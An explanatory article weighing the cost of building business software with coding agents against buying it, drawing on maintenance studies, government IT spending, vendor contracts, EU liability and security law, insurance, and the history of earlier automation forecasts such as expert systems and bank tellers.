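These are generalisations from a small number of large systems, not physical laws. But the National Bureau of Standards heard much the same from federal agencies and private companies, where well-designed code had deteriorated through an "endless succession" of quick fixes. It also pointed out that successful programs create more work because people who like them ask for more features. Changes in the law were a particular problem because the deadline often left programmers little time, and the change could be "a nightmare" if the affected rules were scattered through the code.

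A home-made payroll program that works perfectly in January may be wrong by April because the law has changed. Some programs need much less upkeep. A tool that merges PDF files has to keep working after updates to the computer it runs on, but new laws don't change how it should merge files.

### What the American government spends on existing systems

The most recent official figure is higher than those from the 1980s. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016) put the share at about 75 percent for fiscal year 2015 and found that 5,233 of roughly 7,000 federal IT investments were spending all their money on operations and maintenance.

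The 80 percent figure covers all information technology, including equipment and networks, so it is not the lifecycle share for software. In a 2025 report on ageing systems, GAO described it as what agencies typically report. The government also keeps some systems for decades, which raises the share, so a company that replaces its software every six years would have a very different budget.

The same 2026 audit covers the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for projects that replace old systems to save money. By June 2025 the fund had invested in 68 unclassified projects. Of these, 24 were expected to save a total of about $1.06 billion but had saved only $13.5 million so far. GAO did not find this surprising, since nearly all the savings were due in the 2027 fiscal year or later. But of six completed projects with at least a year of results, four had missed their targets or were on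 course to miss them. Officials gave reasons such as dropped features and migration that cost more than planned.

The Department of Veterans Affairs expected to save $210 million with a new system for verifying veterans' identities. It has since cut the estimate to $35 million, because it kept paying for existing licences that its original calculation left out. A firm could easily make the same mistake if it builds a replacement for a subscription product and then finds that one department still needs the old one. These projects mostly began before coding agents were in wide use, so they don't show what replacement costs now. Agents would have helped with the programming, but probably not with overlooked licence costs.

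### How much cheaper code would save

The critics' argument is partly arithmetic. Let *d* be development's share of lifecycle cost, *a* the fraction by which AI cuts development cost, and *u* the fraction by which it cuts upkeep. The total then falls by

$$\text{saving} = d \times a + (1-d) \times u$$

If development is 30 percent of the total and AI cuts it by 90 percent, the total falls by 27 percent. Upkeep would then make up 96 percent of what remains. If AI also halves upkeep, the total falls by 62 percent. The uncertainty about development's share matters less than the uncertainty about upkeep:

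| Development's share of lifecycle cost | Total saving if development costs 90% less | Total saving if upkeep also halves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 58% |
| 30% | 27% | 62% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% |

The 27 percent is probably too low, however, because it assumes that AI makes the first version cheap but leaves every later feature at the old price. An agent that can write a payroll program could probably add a holiday calendar to it too. If all the upkeep is maintenance and Lientz and Swanson's split applies, customers' requests account for about 29 of the 70 points of upkeep. Making those requests 90 percent cheaper would save another 26 points, so the total cost would fall by 53 percent even if fixing and adapting the software cost as much as before.

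Anyone who quotes the 60 to 80 percent figure against the forecasts should therefore say what it includes. If much of it is new features, AI will reduce it more than the critics suggest. The survey also left out hosting and other running costs. Counting them would make new features a smaller share of upkeep and lower the percentage saved somewhat.

### Why firms buy things at all

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has costs, because buyers have to specify what they want, agree a contract and enforce it. A firm does the work itself when organising it internally costs less than that. According to Kahn, firms tend to buy standard goods, because contracts for them are easy to write, and to make things that are unusual or whose requirements change quickly.

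Oliver Williamson later identified the three features of a deal that matter most. One is asset specificity, or how far the deal requires the kind of specialised investment that Teece described. A firm that has shaped its staff's work around a vendor's product has made such an investment, and the vendor can use this to raise the price. The other two are how often the parties deal with each other and how uncertain it is what the contract should cover. Klotz draws on a review of 191 articles on outsourcing, which found that specificity, strategic importance and uncertainty were the most consistent predictors of whether firms kept computing work in-house. Firms that outsourced mainly to save money were less satisfied.

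By this reasoning, most firms should buy payroll software, since one employer's needs are much like another's. AI affects the choice between building and buying in both directions. Oliver Hart told Kahn that vendors should be able to customise their products more cheaply, which weakens the case for building. But some vendors make money by locking in their customers' data or charging fees to move it, and Hart thinks this may push some customers to build their own software. He did not think it was obvious which effect would be larger.

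A firm that builds software with AI still depends on suppliers. Klotz points out that the firm owns its code but usually pays an AI company, based on usage, for the model that produces it. That company may also see the firm's source code and business rules. The firm can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines, but open models tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones. Klotz still considers this dependence milder than dependence on a software vendor, because the code is portable and several companies offer comparable models.

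### A five-year example

Suppose a firm pays $120,000 a year for a business application, or $600,000 over five years. With coding agents, it could build its own version for $80,000. If upkeep costs $150,000 a year, the firm's version costs $830,000 over the five years, and the firm should keep its subscription. If upkeep costs $50,000 a year, the total is $330,000, and the firm should build.

Building breaks even when upkeep costs $104,000 a year:

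$$\frac{600{,}000 - 80{,}000}{5} = 104{,}000$$

If AI made the first version free, the break-even point would rise only to $120,000, so further cuts to the already low cost of writing code would have little effect on the decision.

If the same program had cost $800,000 to build before coding agents, the subscription would have been cheaper even if upkeep were free. After a 90 percent fall in development costs, the better choice depends on upkeep. This may now be true of many products, so the forecasters are right that cheaper code matters.

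In the cost formula from Malo and colleagues, the $80,000 would have to cover writing the program, checking it and migrating to it. They include the AI company's charges for writing and testing in those costs. Software written by AI doesn't have to use AI when it runs, so upkeep includes charges for running a model only if the program needs one. The formula also includes the expected cost of failure and the costs of legal responsibility, which the example leaves out. A 5 percent chance each year of a $400,000 mistake would add $20,000 a year to the cost of building.

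The example also understates the cost of buying, because customers have to connect and administer the products they rent. If this work costs $20,000 a year more than it would for a home-made program, the break-even point rises to $124,000.

A budget of about $100,000 a year would probably not cover the full cost of one experienced software engineer in the United States. One engineer also can't be on call every night, and may leave. The firm could manage if the program needed only a few hours a month from an existing employee, so one firm might be able to maintain a program when another firm with an identical program could not. Malo and colleagues similarly argue that firms whose staff understand the work well enough to check the program's output may find it much cheaper to build and verify than other buyers would.

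These figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. Malo and colleagues describe a test that would supply them but have not run it. Researchers would choose a task and decide what counts as acceptable before an agent starts building. They would then record the model charges, staff time, checking, hosting, integration and later maintenance, and compare the total with the price of buying software for the same customer and period.

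### Sharing the bill among customers

A vendor pays for most upkeep once and spreads the cost over all its customers. It might spend $3 million a year on upkeep, twenty times the $150,000 that the firm in the example would spend on its own version, because the vendor's product has to suit many kinds of customer. Split among 1,000 customers, that is only $3,000 each.

Lorenz Ekerdt, an economist at Stony Brook, told Kahn that software companies also have the code reviews and security procedures that other firms would have to invent. He accepts that AI could automate some of this, but thinks firms outside the software business would very likely get it wrong.

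Sharing the cost of upkeep saves less money as that cost falls. If agents cut everyone's upkeep by 90 percent, the vendor in the example would spend $300 per customer and the firm $15,000. The vendor would still be fifty times cheaper, but the saving would shrink from $147,000 a year to $14,700. A firm might well give up that saving for a program that fits its work exactly, or to stop worrying about price rises.

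Customers don't automatically benefit from a vendor's low costs. With $50,000 of upkeep, building costs the firm an average of $66,000 a year, so a vendor charging $120,000 would have to cut its price by about 45 percent to match. Klotz expects vendors to spend what they save with AI on new features instead of lowering prices. They may be less free to do so if customers have a realistic alternative.

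### Which software firms might build

Klotz sorts business software into four types by how complex it is, how closely it has to fit a particular firm, and how heavily the law regulates it.

| Type | Examples | Klotz's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity utilities | Internal tools, simple dashboards, basic workflow automation | Build by default |
| Differentiating custom applications | Features for the firm's own customers, competitive analytics | Consider building first |
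| Regulated standard applications | Personnel systems in regulated industries, financial reporting, health records | Buy from a certified vendor |
| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, supply chain platforms, the core of a company-wide finance and operations system | Buy, and perhaps build add-ons |

Klotz recommends that firms build commodity utilities, although under transaction-cost theory a firm would normally buy a generic tool. The level of regulation explains his advice better than how closely the software has to fit the firm. He would build the two types with light or moderate compliance requirements and buy the two with heavy ones. A dashboard for the sales team costs little to maintain and does little harm if it breaks. Payroll is closer to the regulated standard type, because its rules are much the same for every employer and an error can break the law.

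Klotz based this classification on theory and on what AI could do in early 2026, and he says it needs testing against real decisions. Agents have improved since then, and he expected the boundaries to move. He adds that, for every type, the firm needs people who can direct agents and check what they produce. He thinks a firm with such people is more likely to replace individual modules than a whole system. It might keep the vendor's payroll engine, for example, and build its own screen for approving overtime.

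### Agents could cut upkeep too

One obvious objection is that AI will also help maintain software after the first version is written. In the example with $150,000 of upkeep, a 31 percent fall in that cost would make building the cheaper choice, so agents wouldn't have to do all the maintenance. Klotz expects a moderate reduction in operating costs, partly offset by new ones, such as charges for AI models and extra checking of the code they write.

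AI agents seem well suited to some parts of upkeep. An agent can look for the cause of a fault, write a fix and rerun the tests overnight. Adapting a program to a new file format or operating system is also often a clearly defined job. Experiments are needed to establish whether agents can do such work reliably for months, and careless changes could make later ones harder.

Documentation may be an even better candidate. The managers in Lientz and Swanson's larger survey ranked poor documentation first among their most severe maintenance problems. GAO described programmers who struggled with software others had written, and some organisations rebuilt an entire system because that was less trouble than understanding the old one. An agent can read undocumented code quickly and explain it. When code is cheap to write, rebuilding also becomes a more ordinary way to maintain a program. A firm might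 replace a small tool every year instead of repairing it, although it would have to check each new version and transfer the data.

Other parts of maintenance depend less on programming. When GAO asked federal installations what would do most to reduce maintenance, 171 of 409 chose a better definition of users' requirements at the start. *Problems in application software maintenance* analysed the difficulties reported by the 487 organisations and grouped them into six factors, including user knowledge and programmers' effectiveness. User knowledge, meaning how well people understand the system and have learned to use it, accounted for about 60 percent of the variation that the problems had in common.

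Writing code faster doesn't settle what the payroll department wants, and a coding agent could even add to the work. At one site GAO visited, managers approved changes based on whether programmers had time, not whether anyone needed them, and one application there had accumulated 158 modifications. If an agent always has time, requests may multiply. But agents could also ask users what they need and show them a working version within minutes, which would address the problem that GAO's respondents chose.

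Hosting bills will probably fall more slowly than repair costs, because hosting requires equipment and electricity as well as labour. Klotz expects people to remain heavily involved in quality assurance, security oversight and decisions about changing requirements. That seems plausible for payroll software in the near term, but much less so for a tool that crops photographs, because any member of staff can see whether the result is right.

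### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Upkeep can suddenly become urgent, which five-year averages don't show. In October 2026, two critical flaws became known in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind millions of websites. An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in. On 20 October, the PHP Foundation warned users to prepare for an update, after reports that a working attack tool called PHP2Shell was available, with a video showing how it worked (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*).

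The fixes came out on 21 October. Several security companies had detected attempts to exploit the flaws before then, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). Security agencies told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take their systems offline.

A firm whose home-made payroll program ran on PHP that week needed somebody to see the warning, know that the program used PHP, and find out which version it was. Before the fix arrived, they had to decide whether to disconnect the program, perhaps with payday approaching. Then they had to install the fix, check that payroll still worked, and look for signs that an attacker had already got in. In the most exposed server set-up, the attack could succeed before any of the firm's own code ran, so even a perfectly written login page would not have stopped it.

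Firms that had neglected earlier updates had a harder time. Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) identifies sites on PHP 8.1 or older as the hardest to fix, presumably because many had to move to a newer version first, which can break programs written for the old one.

A firm that rented its payroll program could leave this work to the vendor, which had to do it once for all its customers. But buying software did not always remove the work. Kovacs (2026), in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, reports that Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat all issued advisories. Customers who run such companies' products on their own premises generally have to install updates themselves. A vendor that reacts slowly also exposes all its customers at once.

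Coding agents could have done much of this work. An agent could watch for warnings, find every copy of PHP a firm runs, try the fix on a test system and report the result within the hour.

Emergency fixes may take few hours. In Lientz and Swanson's survey, they took 12.4 percent of maintenance effort, which would be about $6,200 of a $50,000 annual upkeep budget. But a firm that needs a response within a day has to pay somebody to be available all year, or let an AI agent shut down payroll on its own judgement.

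## What contracts and the law require of a software supplier

When a vendor repairs a flaw like PHP2Shell for its customers, it may be keeping a promise, obeying a law or just protecting its business. Critics of the AI forecasts often say customers pay partly for someone to be responsible. INSEAD Knowledge, for example, warned firms that they would have nobody to sue. Some large vendors publish their standard contracts, so anyone can check what a customer might get by suing.

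### Salesforce's terms

Salesforce's standard contract, the *Main Services Agreement* (last updated 1 June 2026), commits the company to using "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its online services running at all hours. It doesn't specify an uptime percentage. (A promise of 99.9 percent would allow just under nine hours of downtime a year.) The commitment excludes planned maintenance and events beyond Salesforce's reasonable control, such as an attack that floods its servers with traffic. The price includes standard support, with no stated response time, and customers can pay for better support. A customer with enough bargaining power can get stronger promises written into its order form, which overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict. A specialist payroll vendor might promise more than Salesforce does in this general agreement.

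Salesforce promises to maintain appropriate safeguards for customers' data. It also warrants that it won't materially reduce overall security during the subscription and that the service will work materially as the documentation describes. If Salesforce breaches either warranty and doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of being notified, the customer's only remedy is to cancel and get a refund of the fees prepaid for the remaining months.

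An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim. Salesforce's indemnity covers third parties' claims that the service infringes their intellectual property, but not claims from an employee whose bank details leaked or a client who lost money because of a fault. In return, the customer indemnifies Salesforce against a longer list of claims, including those arising from the customer's own data, unless Salesforce's breach caused them.

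Salesforce limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the service in the twelve months before the first incident. It excludes lost profits, business interruption and the cost of buying a replacement service, as far as the law allows. When Salesforce helps set up its marketing product, it caps liability at the fees for that work.

Several other clauses affect the choice between building and buying. Salesforce doesn't guarantee that its connections to other companies' applications will continue, and it can withdraw one without a refund if the other application no longer works acceptably with its product. So customers have no firm right to the integrations that make the product attractive. They also may not use their access to copy the product's features, except where the law permits it. A firm whose coding agent logged in to study and imitate the screens could be in breach.

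Renewal terms favour customers who keep their subscriptions unchanged. Subscriptions renew for a year unless either side gives 30 days' notice, and a customer that renews with fewer seats loses its old price per seat. A firm that replaced a third of its seats with a tool it built itself might therefore save much less than a third of its bill.

### How much cover the customer is buying

The firm in the earlier cost example paid $120,000 a year for its software and faced a 5 percent yearly chance of a $400,000 mistake. If *F* is the annual fee, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of it in a given year, the most the firm can expect to recover under a cap of one year's fees is

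$$p \times \min(L, F)$$

That comes to $6,000 a year, against an expected loss of $20,000. The cover is worth at most *p* times the fee, which here is 5 percent of the subscription. It is probably worth less, because the firm would have to prove a breach, pay lawyers and show that the contract doesn't exclude its kind of loss. If the $400,000 were all lost profit, the firm would recover nothing.

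In Law Insider's *K Notes Salesforce* (2020), the lawyer Darlene Tonelli recommended that buyers exposed by the cap consider insurance for losses above it. She also told them to have their own security team check the vendor, even if the contract contains assurances.

Salesforce's 2008 *Master Subscription Agreement* was harsher than later terms in one respect, because it disclaimed all liability for losing or damaging customers' data. Salesforce grew into one of the world's largest software companies while offering terms like these, so customers were probably not paying mainly for the right to compensation.

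But the vendor has more reason to be careful than the cap suggests. If a fault hit 1,000 customers paying $120,000 each, the vendor could face up to $120 million in claims and would also lose some of those customers' renewals. The vendor is therefore under more pressure to avoid faults than an in-house developer, who answers to only one employer, and a customer benefits from that pressure even if it never sues.

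The vendor's security certificate is also useful to customers even if nothing goes wrong. If the system fails, a manager who chose an established supplier can more easily explain the decision than one who approved a program built in-house. That may matter a lot to the manager, even when it does little for the firm.

### The EU's new product liability rules

European law will soon make software suppliers liable to injured people for some harm, and no contract can limit that liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including software that a vendor runs remotely and rents out. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts will presume a defect in some cases, for example after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

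The EU's new product liability rules cover products placed on the market or first put into use from 9 December 2026. Each member state has to pass its own law, and less than four months before the start date, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so and twelve with drafts. Software released before that date stays under the 1985 directive unless somebody substantially modifies it, so the change will be gradual.

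For a business customer, the new rules do very little. Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person didn't use for work

The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. If a payroll program files the wrong tax return and the employer has to pay a penalty, the employer can't claim under the directive, because it is a company and has lost only money. An underpaid employee can't claim either, because they too have lost only money. Corrupted payroll records aren't covered because they are work data. The employer can rely only on its contract and any other rights under national law.

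The rules could matter more to a firm that builds its own software. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product "for their own use", and liability can begin when the firm first uses it commercially. Suppose a warehouse company uses a coding agent to write a program that steers its forklifts, and one of them hits a delivery driver. The driver could have claimed against a vendor if the company had bought the program, but here the company is itself the manufacturer. It would probably also be liable for any faulty open-source component the agent had included. It is less clear whether the driver could claim against the AI company that supplied the agent, since the directive doesn't count "mere source code" as a product.

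Small developers are in a similar position once they release their software. The Austrian communications consultant Alex Januschewsky makes tools with Anthropic's Claude Code and plans to start testing an app with other users in mid-December. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the liability rules matter more to small businesses that build software than the EU's AI Act does. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

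The position on financial losses could still change. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

### A legal duty to supply security updates

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to issue security updates for hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. The product liability directive can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a missing security update, but it doesn't require anyone to issue one.

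The reporting rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These rules also apply to older products, and were already in force during the PHP emergency in October.

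The main duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Security updates must be free, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a product made specially for it. Each update must stay available for at least ten years. The European Commission published guidance on the law in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), written that September, still gives the December 2027 start date.

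These upkeep requirements don't apply to most subscription software. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's view, the customer must receive software to run on its own systems, so a program that the vendor runs remotely is usually not covered. The law does cover the vendor's servers if an installed product, such as a phone app, needs them to work. Otherwise, medium-sized and large cloud companies have security duties under a separate directive, NIS 2.

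A program that a firm builds and uses internally is also outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody supplies it commercially. The firm avoids the paperwork, but no manufacturer has a duty to repair the program. The firm still benefits from the law indirectly if it uses a commercial database or operating system whose maker must issue updates.

| | Rented and run by the vendor | Bought and installed | Built for internal use |
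|---|---|---|---|
| Updates under the Cyber Resilience Act | Usually not covered | Vendor must supply them, for products sold from December 2027 | Not covered |
| Who is liable if a defect injures someone | Vendor | Vendor | The firm |
| Who pays for the firm's lost money | Vendor, within the contract's limits | Vendor, within the contract's limits | The firm, or its insurer |

### Air Canada's chatbot

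A firm generally has to answer to its own customers for the software it uses, whoever supplies it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

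Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

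The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny, but the reasoning is ordinary and probably applies whether a firm rents its chatbot or builds one. Similarly, an employer that underpays its staff still owes them the wages, even if the payroll vendor made the error. The vendor's contract only determines how much the employer can recover from the vendor. A liability cap of a year's fees would hardly matter in a case as small as Moffatt's, but it would matter if the same wrong answer had gone to 10,000 passengers.

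### Insurers step back

A firm that builds its own software could buy insurance in place of a vendor's promise, but some insurers are narrowing what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that remove generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point.

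General liability insurance mostly pays for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, so Verisk's clauses would rarely affect a payroll mistake. An exclusion in a professional liability policy is more worrying, because such policies pay when a firm's faulty work costs a client money. It is unclear whether a claim over an ordinary program "arises from" AI just because a coding agent wrote it, and insurers and their customers may go to court over it.

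These exclusions don't clearly favour software vendors over firms that build their own software. Vendors also write code with AI and put AI features in their products, so their own policies may have the same exclusions. A vendor without insurance could struggle to pay many customers at once, even if each claim were within the cap.

### Selling the assurance separately

Other insurers sell coverage for AI. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers a company against legal claims if an AI tool performs worse than expected and harms a customer. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

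Matching what a vendor provides might not cost much. In the example, the cover under the vendor's cap had an expected value to the firm of at most $6,000 a year. If an insurer charged 50% more than that, the premium would be $9,000, and the yearly upkeep at which building breaks even would fall from $104,000 to $95,000. That would change the decision for only a few firms. A real premium could be far higher, because the insurer would know little about how often a home-made program fails. The insurer might also require an outside audit, but a firm can commission one for its own software just as a vendor does.

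AI developers could also accept responsibility themselves. OpenAI (since 2023) and Anthropic (since 2024) have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, which is close to the indemnity that Salesforce gives. They could go further and host a customer's payroll program, repair it and accept liability up to a year's fees. A start-up could easily copy the wording of a vendor's contract, but customers would want to know that the company could pay and would still exist in five years, so an established AI developer could make the offer more credibly.

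So far, sellers of AI agents seem reluctant to cover financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses its AI agent causes. The new EU rules won't change that, because they will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. An AI developer that agreed to cover such losses, even up to a modest cap, would give business customers roughly what they get from a software vendor now.

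## How earlier automation forecasts turned out

Customers may value a vendor's help line, security updates and limited promises of compensation, but nobody will know for some years whether these keep them paying once AI can copy the software. Earlier automation forecasts, however, are old enough to check. Since about 1980, people have predicted that machines would replace programmers, bank tellers, radiologists and nearly half of all American jobs. Checking each prediction means finding out who made it, what deadline they set, what happened and what they left out. If the critics of today's forecasts are right, we should find that the earlier forecasters often left out upkeep, support or responsibility.

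### Programming without programmers

In *Application development without programmers*, the technology consultant James Martin (1982) promoted a group of products that became known as fourth-generation languages. The user states the result, such as a list of overdue accounts sorted by region, and the system works out the steps that a programmer would have to write out in an older language such as COBOL. Martin wrote in the preface that these languages "promise to change the entire fabric" of the work. He expected many programmers to resist and set no firm deadline for the change.

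Martin was right that non-programmers would make their own software. Most of them used spreadsheets. *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005) projected that by 2012 about 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, and 13 million would say they did some programming, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

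But the number of professionals grew too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million software developers in the United States in 2023. It separately counted about 139,000 "computer programmers", who mainly turn other people's designs into code, down from about 500,000 two decades earlier. Part of that fall is probably due to employers changing job titles. Still, the narrower job of coding seems to have shrunk while demand for software grew faster than the tools reduced the labour each program needed.

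Some people doubted the claims at the time. *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (INPUT, 1985), a market research report subtitled "Potential Unrealized", called them "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of computer languages. It still considered the market attractive, with some qualifications. Years later, Tech Monitor's *From a sister publication, Unix News International* expected programming to become a matter of drawing lines on a screen between a company's functions. It acknowledged that people had suggested this with each new generation of languages, but said that now it "actually looks probable".

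Early evidence on upkeep was favorable. According to EDP Analyzer (1981), the chemical company Monsanto built a materials system with ADF, an application generator. No programming error stopped the system in its first twelve months, so Monsanto did almost no corrective maintenance, and its staff found new features far easier to add than in COBOL. One satisfied customer's first year can't show how such a system ages, but it does suggest that a tool for writing software can also reduce the cost of maintaining it.

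In the late 1980s, vendors also sold tools for computer-aided software engineering, or CASE. An analyst drew diagrams of a company's data and processes, and the more ambitious tools generated a program from them. To change the program, the analyst would change the diagram and generate the code again. Kemerer (1992) reported in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* that, a year after their introduction, 70 percent of the tools were never used and another 25 percent were each used by only one group. Kemerer emphasised how long staff needed to learn them. Vendors had considered maintenance but underestimated the effort of switching to the tools.

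### The Last One

David Tebbutt, the editor of the magazine *Personal Computer World*, said in *The Last One* (1981) that the British product of that name could become the last program ever written by a human being. The user picked steps from menus, such as reading a record from a file, and answered questions about the details. The Last One then wrote the program in BASIC, a simple programming language. The programs Tebbutt watched it produce were usually 100 to 200 lines long, and most took five or six minutes. He found no bugs in them.

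Tebbutt had considered maintenance, which was the reason The Last One existed. In *Development of The Last One*, Tebbutt (1981) recounts that the program's creator, David James, had bought a Wang computer to help run his business and was amazed at the price Wang quoted for changing the software. His partner Scotty Bambury, who ran a tyre company, had a similar experience with another supplier. If a user changed a file's layout, The Last One rewrote every program that used the file.

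Tebbutt also expected cheap programs to enlarge the market and create more computing jobs than they destroyed. The industry did grow in roughly this way, though The Last One had little to do with it. The product had disappeared by 1999, when *The last one*, a short note in the journal *Work Study*, attributed its disappearance to hype.

The technology was too weak to support the claim made for The Last One. Program generators of that period suited business tasks such as recording transactions and updating stock, but they couldn't produce a word processor or a game. The user also had to work out the design, and any remaining faults were in that design. The Last One is therefore poor evidence that forecasts failed because they overlooked upkeep.

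### XCON

Checking orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, was a task that suited automation. Customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that wouldn't work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and wrote instructions for assembling the machine. Digital had tried three times to automate this work with conventional programs and failed.

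In 1978 Digital began working with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University on an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a narrow task. Most of the knowledge was written as if-then rules. The system, first called R1 and later XCON, added missing parts to an order and drew diagrams showing how about 90 components fit together.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reported in *Expert Systems* that XCON configured more than 97 percent of orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers, more quickly and accurately than before. It saved the company $25 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. Digital still employed technical editors, who got more work done and spent their time on the interesting orders.

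The first version had been much less impressive. Digital nearly cancelled the project three times, because people had expected an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. It improved as Digital's staff added rules:

| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 750 | Carnegie Mellon delivers the first version |
| About a year later | About 1,000 | Digital's staff take over maintenance |
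| About 1984 | 2,500 | XCON handles all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1986 | About 3,500 | XCON also handles the more complicated PDP-11 family |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year |

The figures come from several publications, some of which were probably out of date when they appeared, so the jump after 1986 may be smaller than it looks.

Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital, described the handover in *R1 And Beyond*. Most of the engineers in the maintenance group weren't AI experts, and none knew the language the researchers had used to write the system. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system alone. Digital later gave new maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

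Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the prototype into the 1986 product took more than 50 person-years, an average of at least eight people working full time. They also classified the 2,500 or so rules that the staff had added by then. Nearly 40 percent made major refinements to XCON's knowledge and 10 percent made minor ones. About 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 percent gave XCON extra tasks, such as planning where to put the racks on a customer's floor. So about half of the added rules were needed to do the original task properly, and someone who watched the prototype configure a few orders in 1980 could not have seen how much was missing.

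The 1987 figures come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). If half of the 6,200 rules changed in a year, the staff altered about 3,100, roughly four times as many as the first version had contained. That is about twelve every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

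XCON's upkeep was expensive but did not make the system a failure. Upkeep can stop an automation project only if it uses up the savings. As an illustration, if Digital had kept 20 people on XCON at $100,000 each, it would have spent $2 million a year to save $25 million. Bobrow and colleagues also judged the maintenance costly but very worthwhile.

AT&T tackled the same problem a few years later with PROSE, a system for configuring telephone equipment. According to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), PROSE kept its product knowledge in one place, in a form product experts could read, and automatically checked it for contradictions. For one product, staff had needed seven to fourteen days to get a specification to the factory, and PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button.

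AT&T's method made each change easier, but it couldn't reduce the number of changes. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. Wright and colleagues thought the real problem was timing, because developers had to update PROSE whenever AT&T updated a product.

Most early expert systems didn't last as well as XCON. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up systems that companies had reported as successes. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The market, which people had expected to reach $4 billion, reached about a tenth of that.

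Gill concluded that many of these systems were short-lived mainly because users didn't accept them, companies couldn't keep the developers, priorities changed, and teams struggled to move from development to maintenance, not because of technical or economic failure. Software Memories' *AI memories* puts more of the blame on the technology. It lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules, the systems' inability to use large amounts of data, and the false assumption that experts already had all the necessary rules in their heads.

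Gill's evidence is stronger because he collected data on what happened to each system. But his sample probably understates how often the technology was to blame, because systems that never worked would rarely have been reported as successes. In both accounts, maintenance is one of several causes. The expert systems forecast fits the critics' explanation better than any other failed forecast.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

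Forecasts about occupations often use the same reasoning as forecasts about products, though they differ because an employer can give a worker new tasks, while a customer can cancel a subscription. Cash machines do one of a bank teller's main tasks, so many people expected them to replace tellers. In June 2011 President Obama mentioned people using cash machines instead of tellers as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers.

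The job of bank teller survived four decades of cash machines, and the economist James Bessen explained how in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the average branch in an American city went from 20 tellers to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. For every 20 urban tellers in 1988, there were therefore about 18.6 in 2004 (13 × 1.43). Tellers also spent less of their day handling cash and more of it selling the bank's other services.

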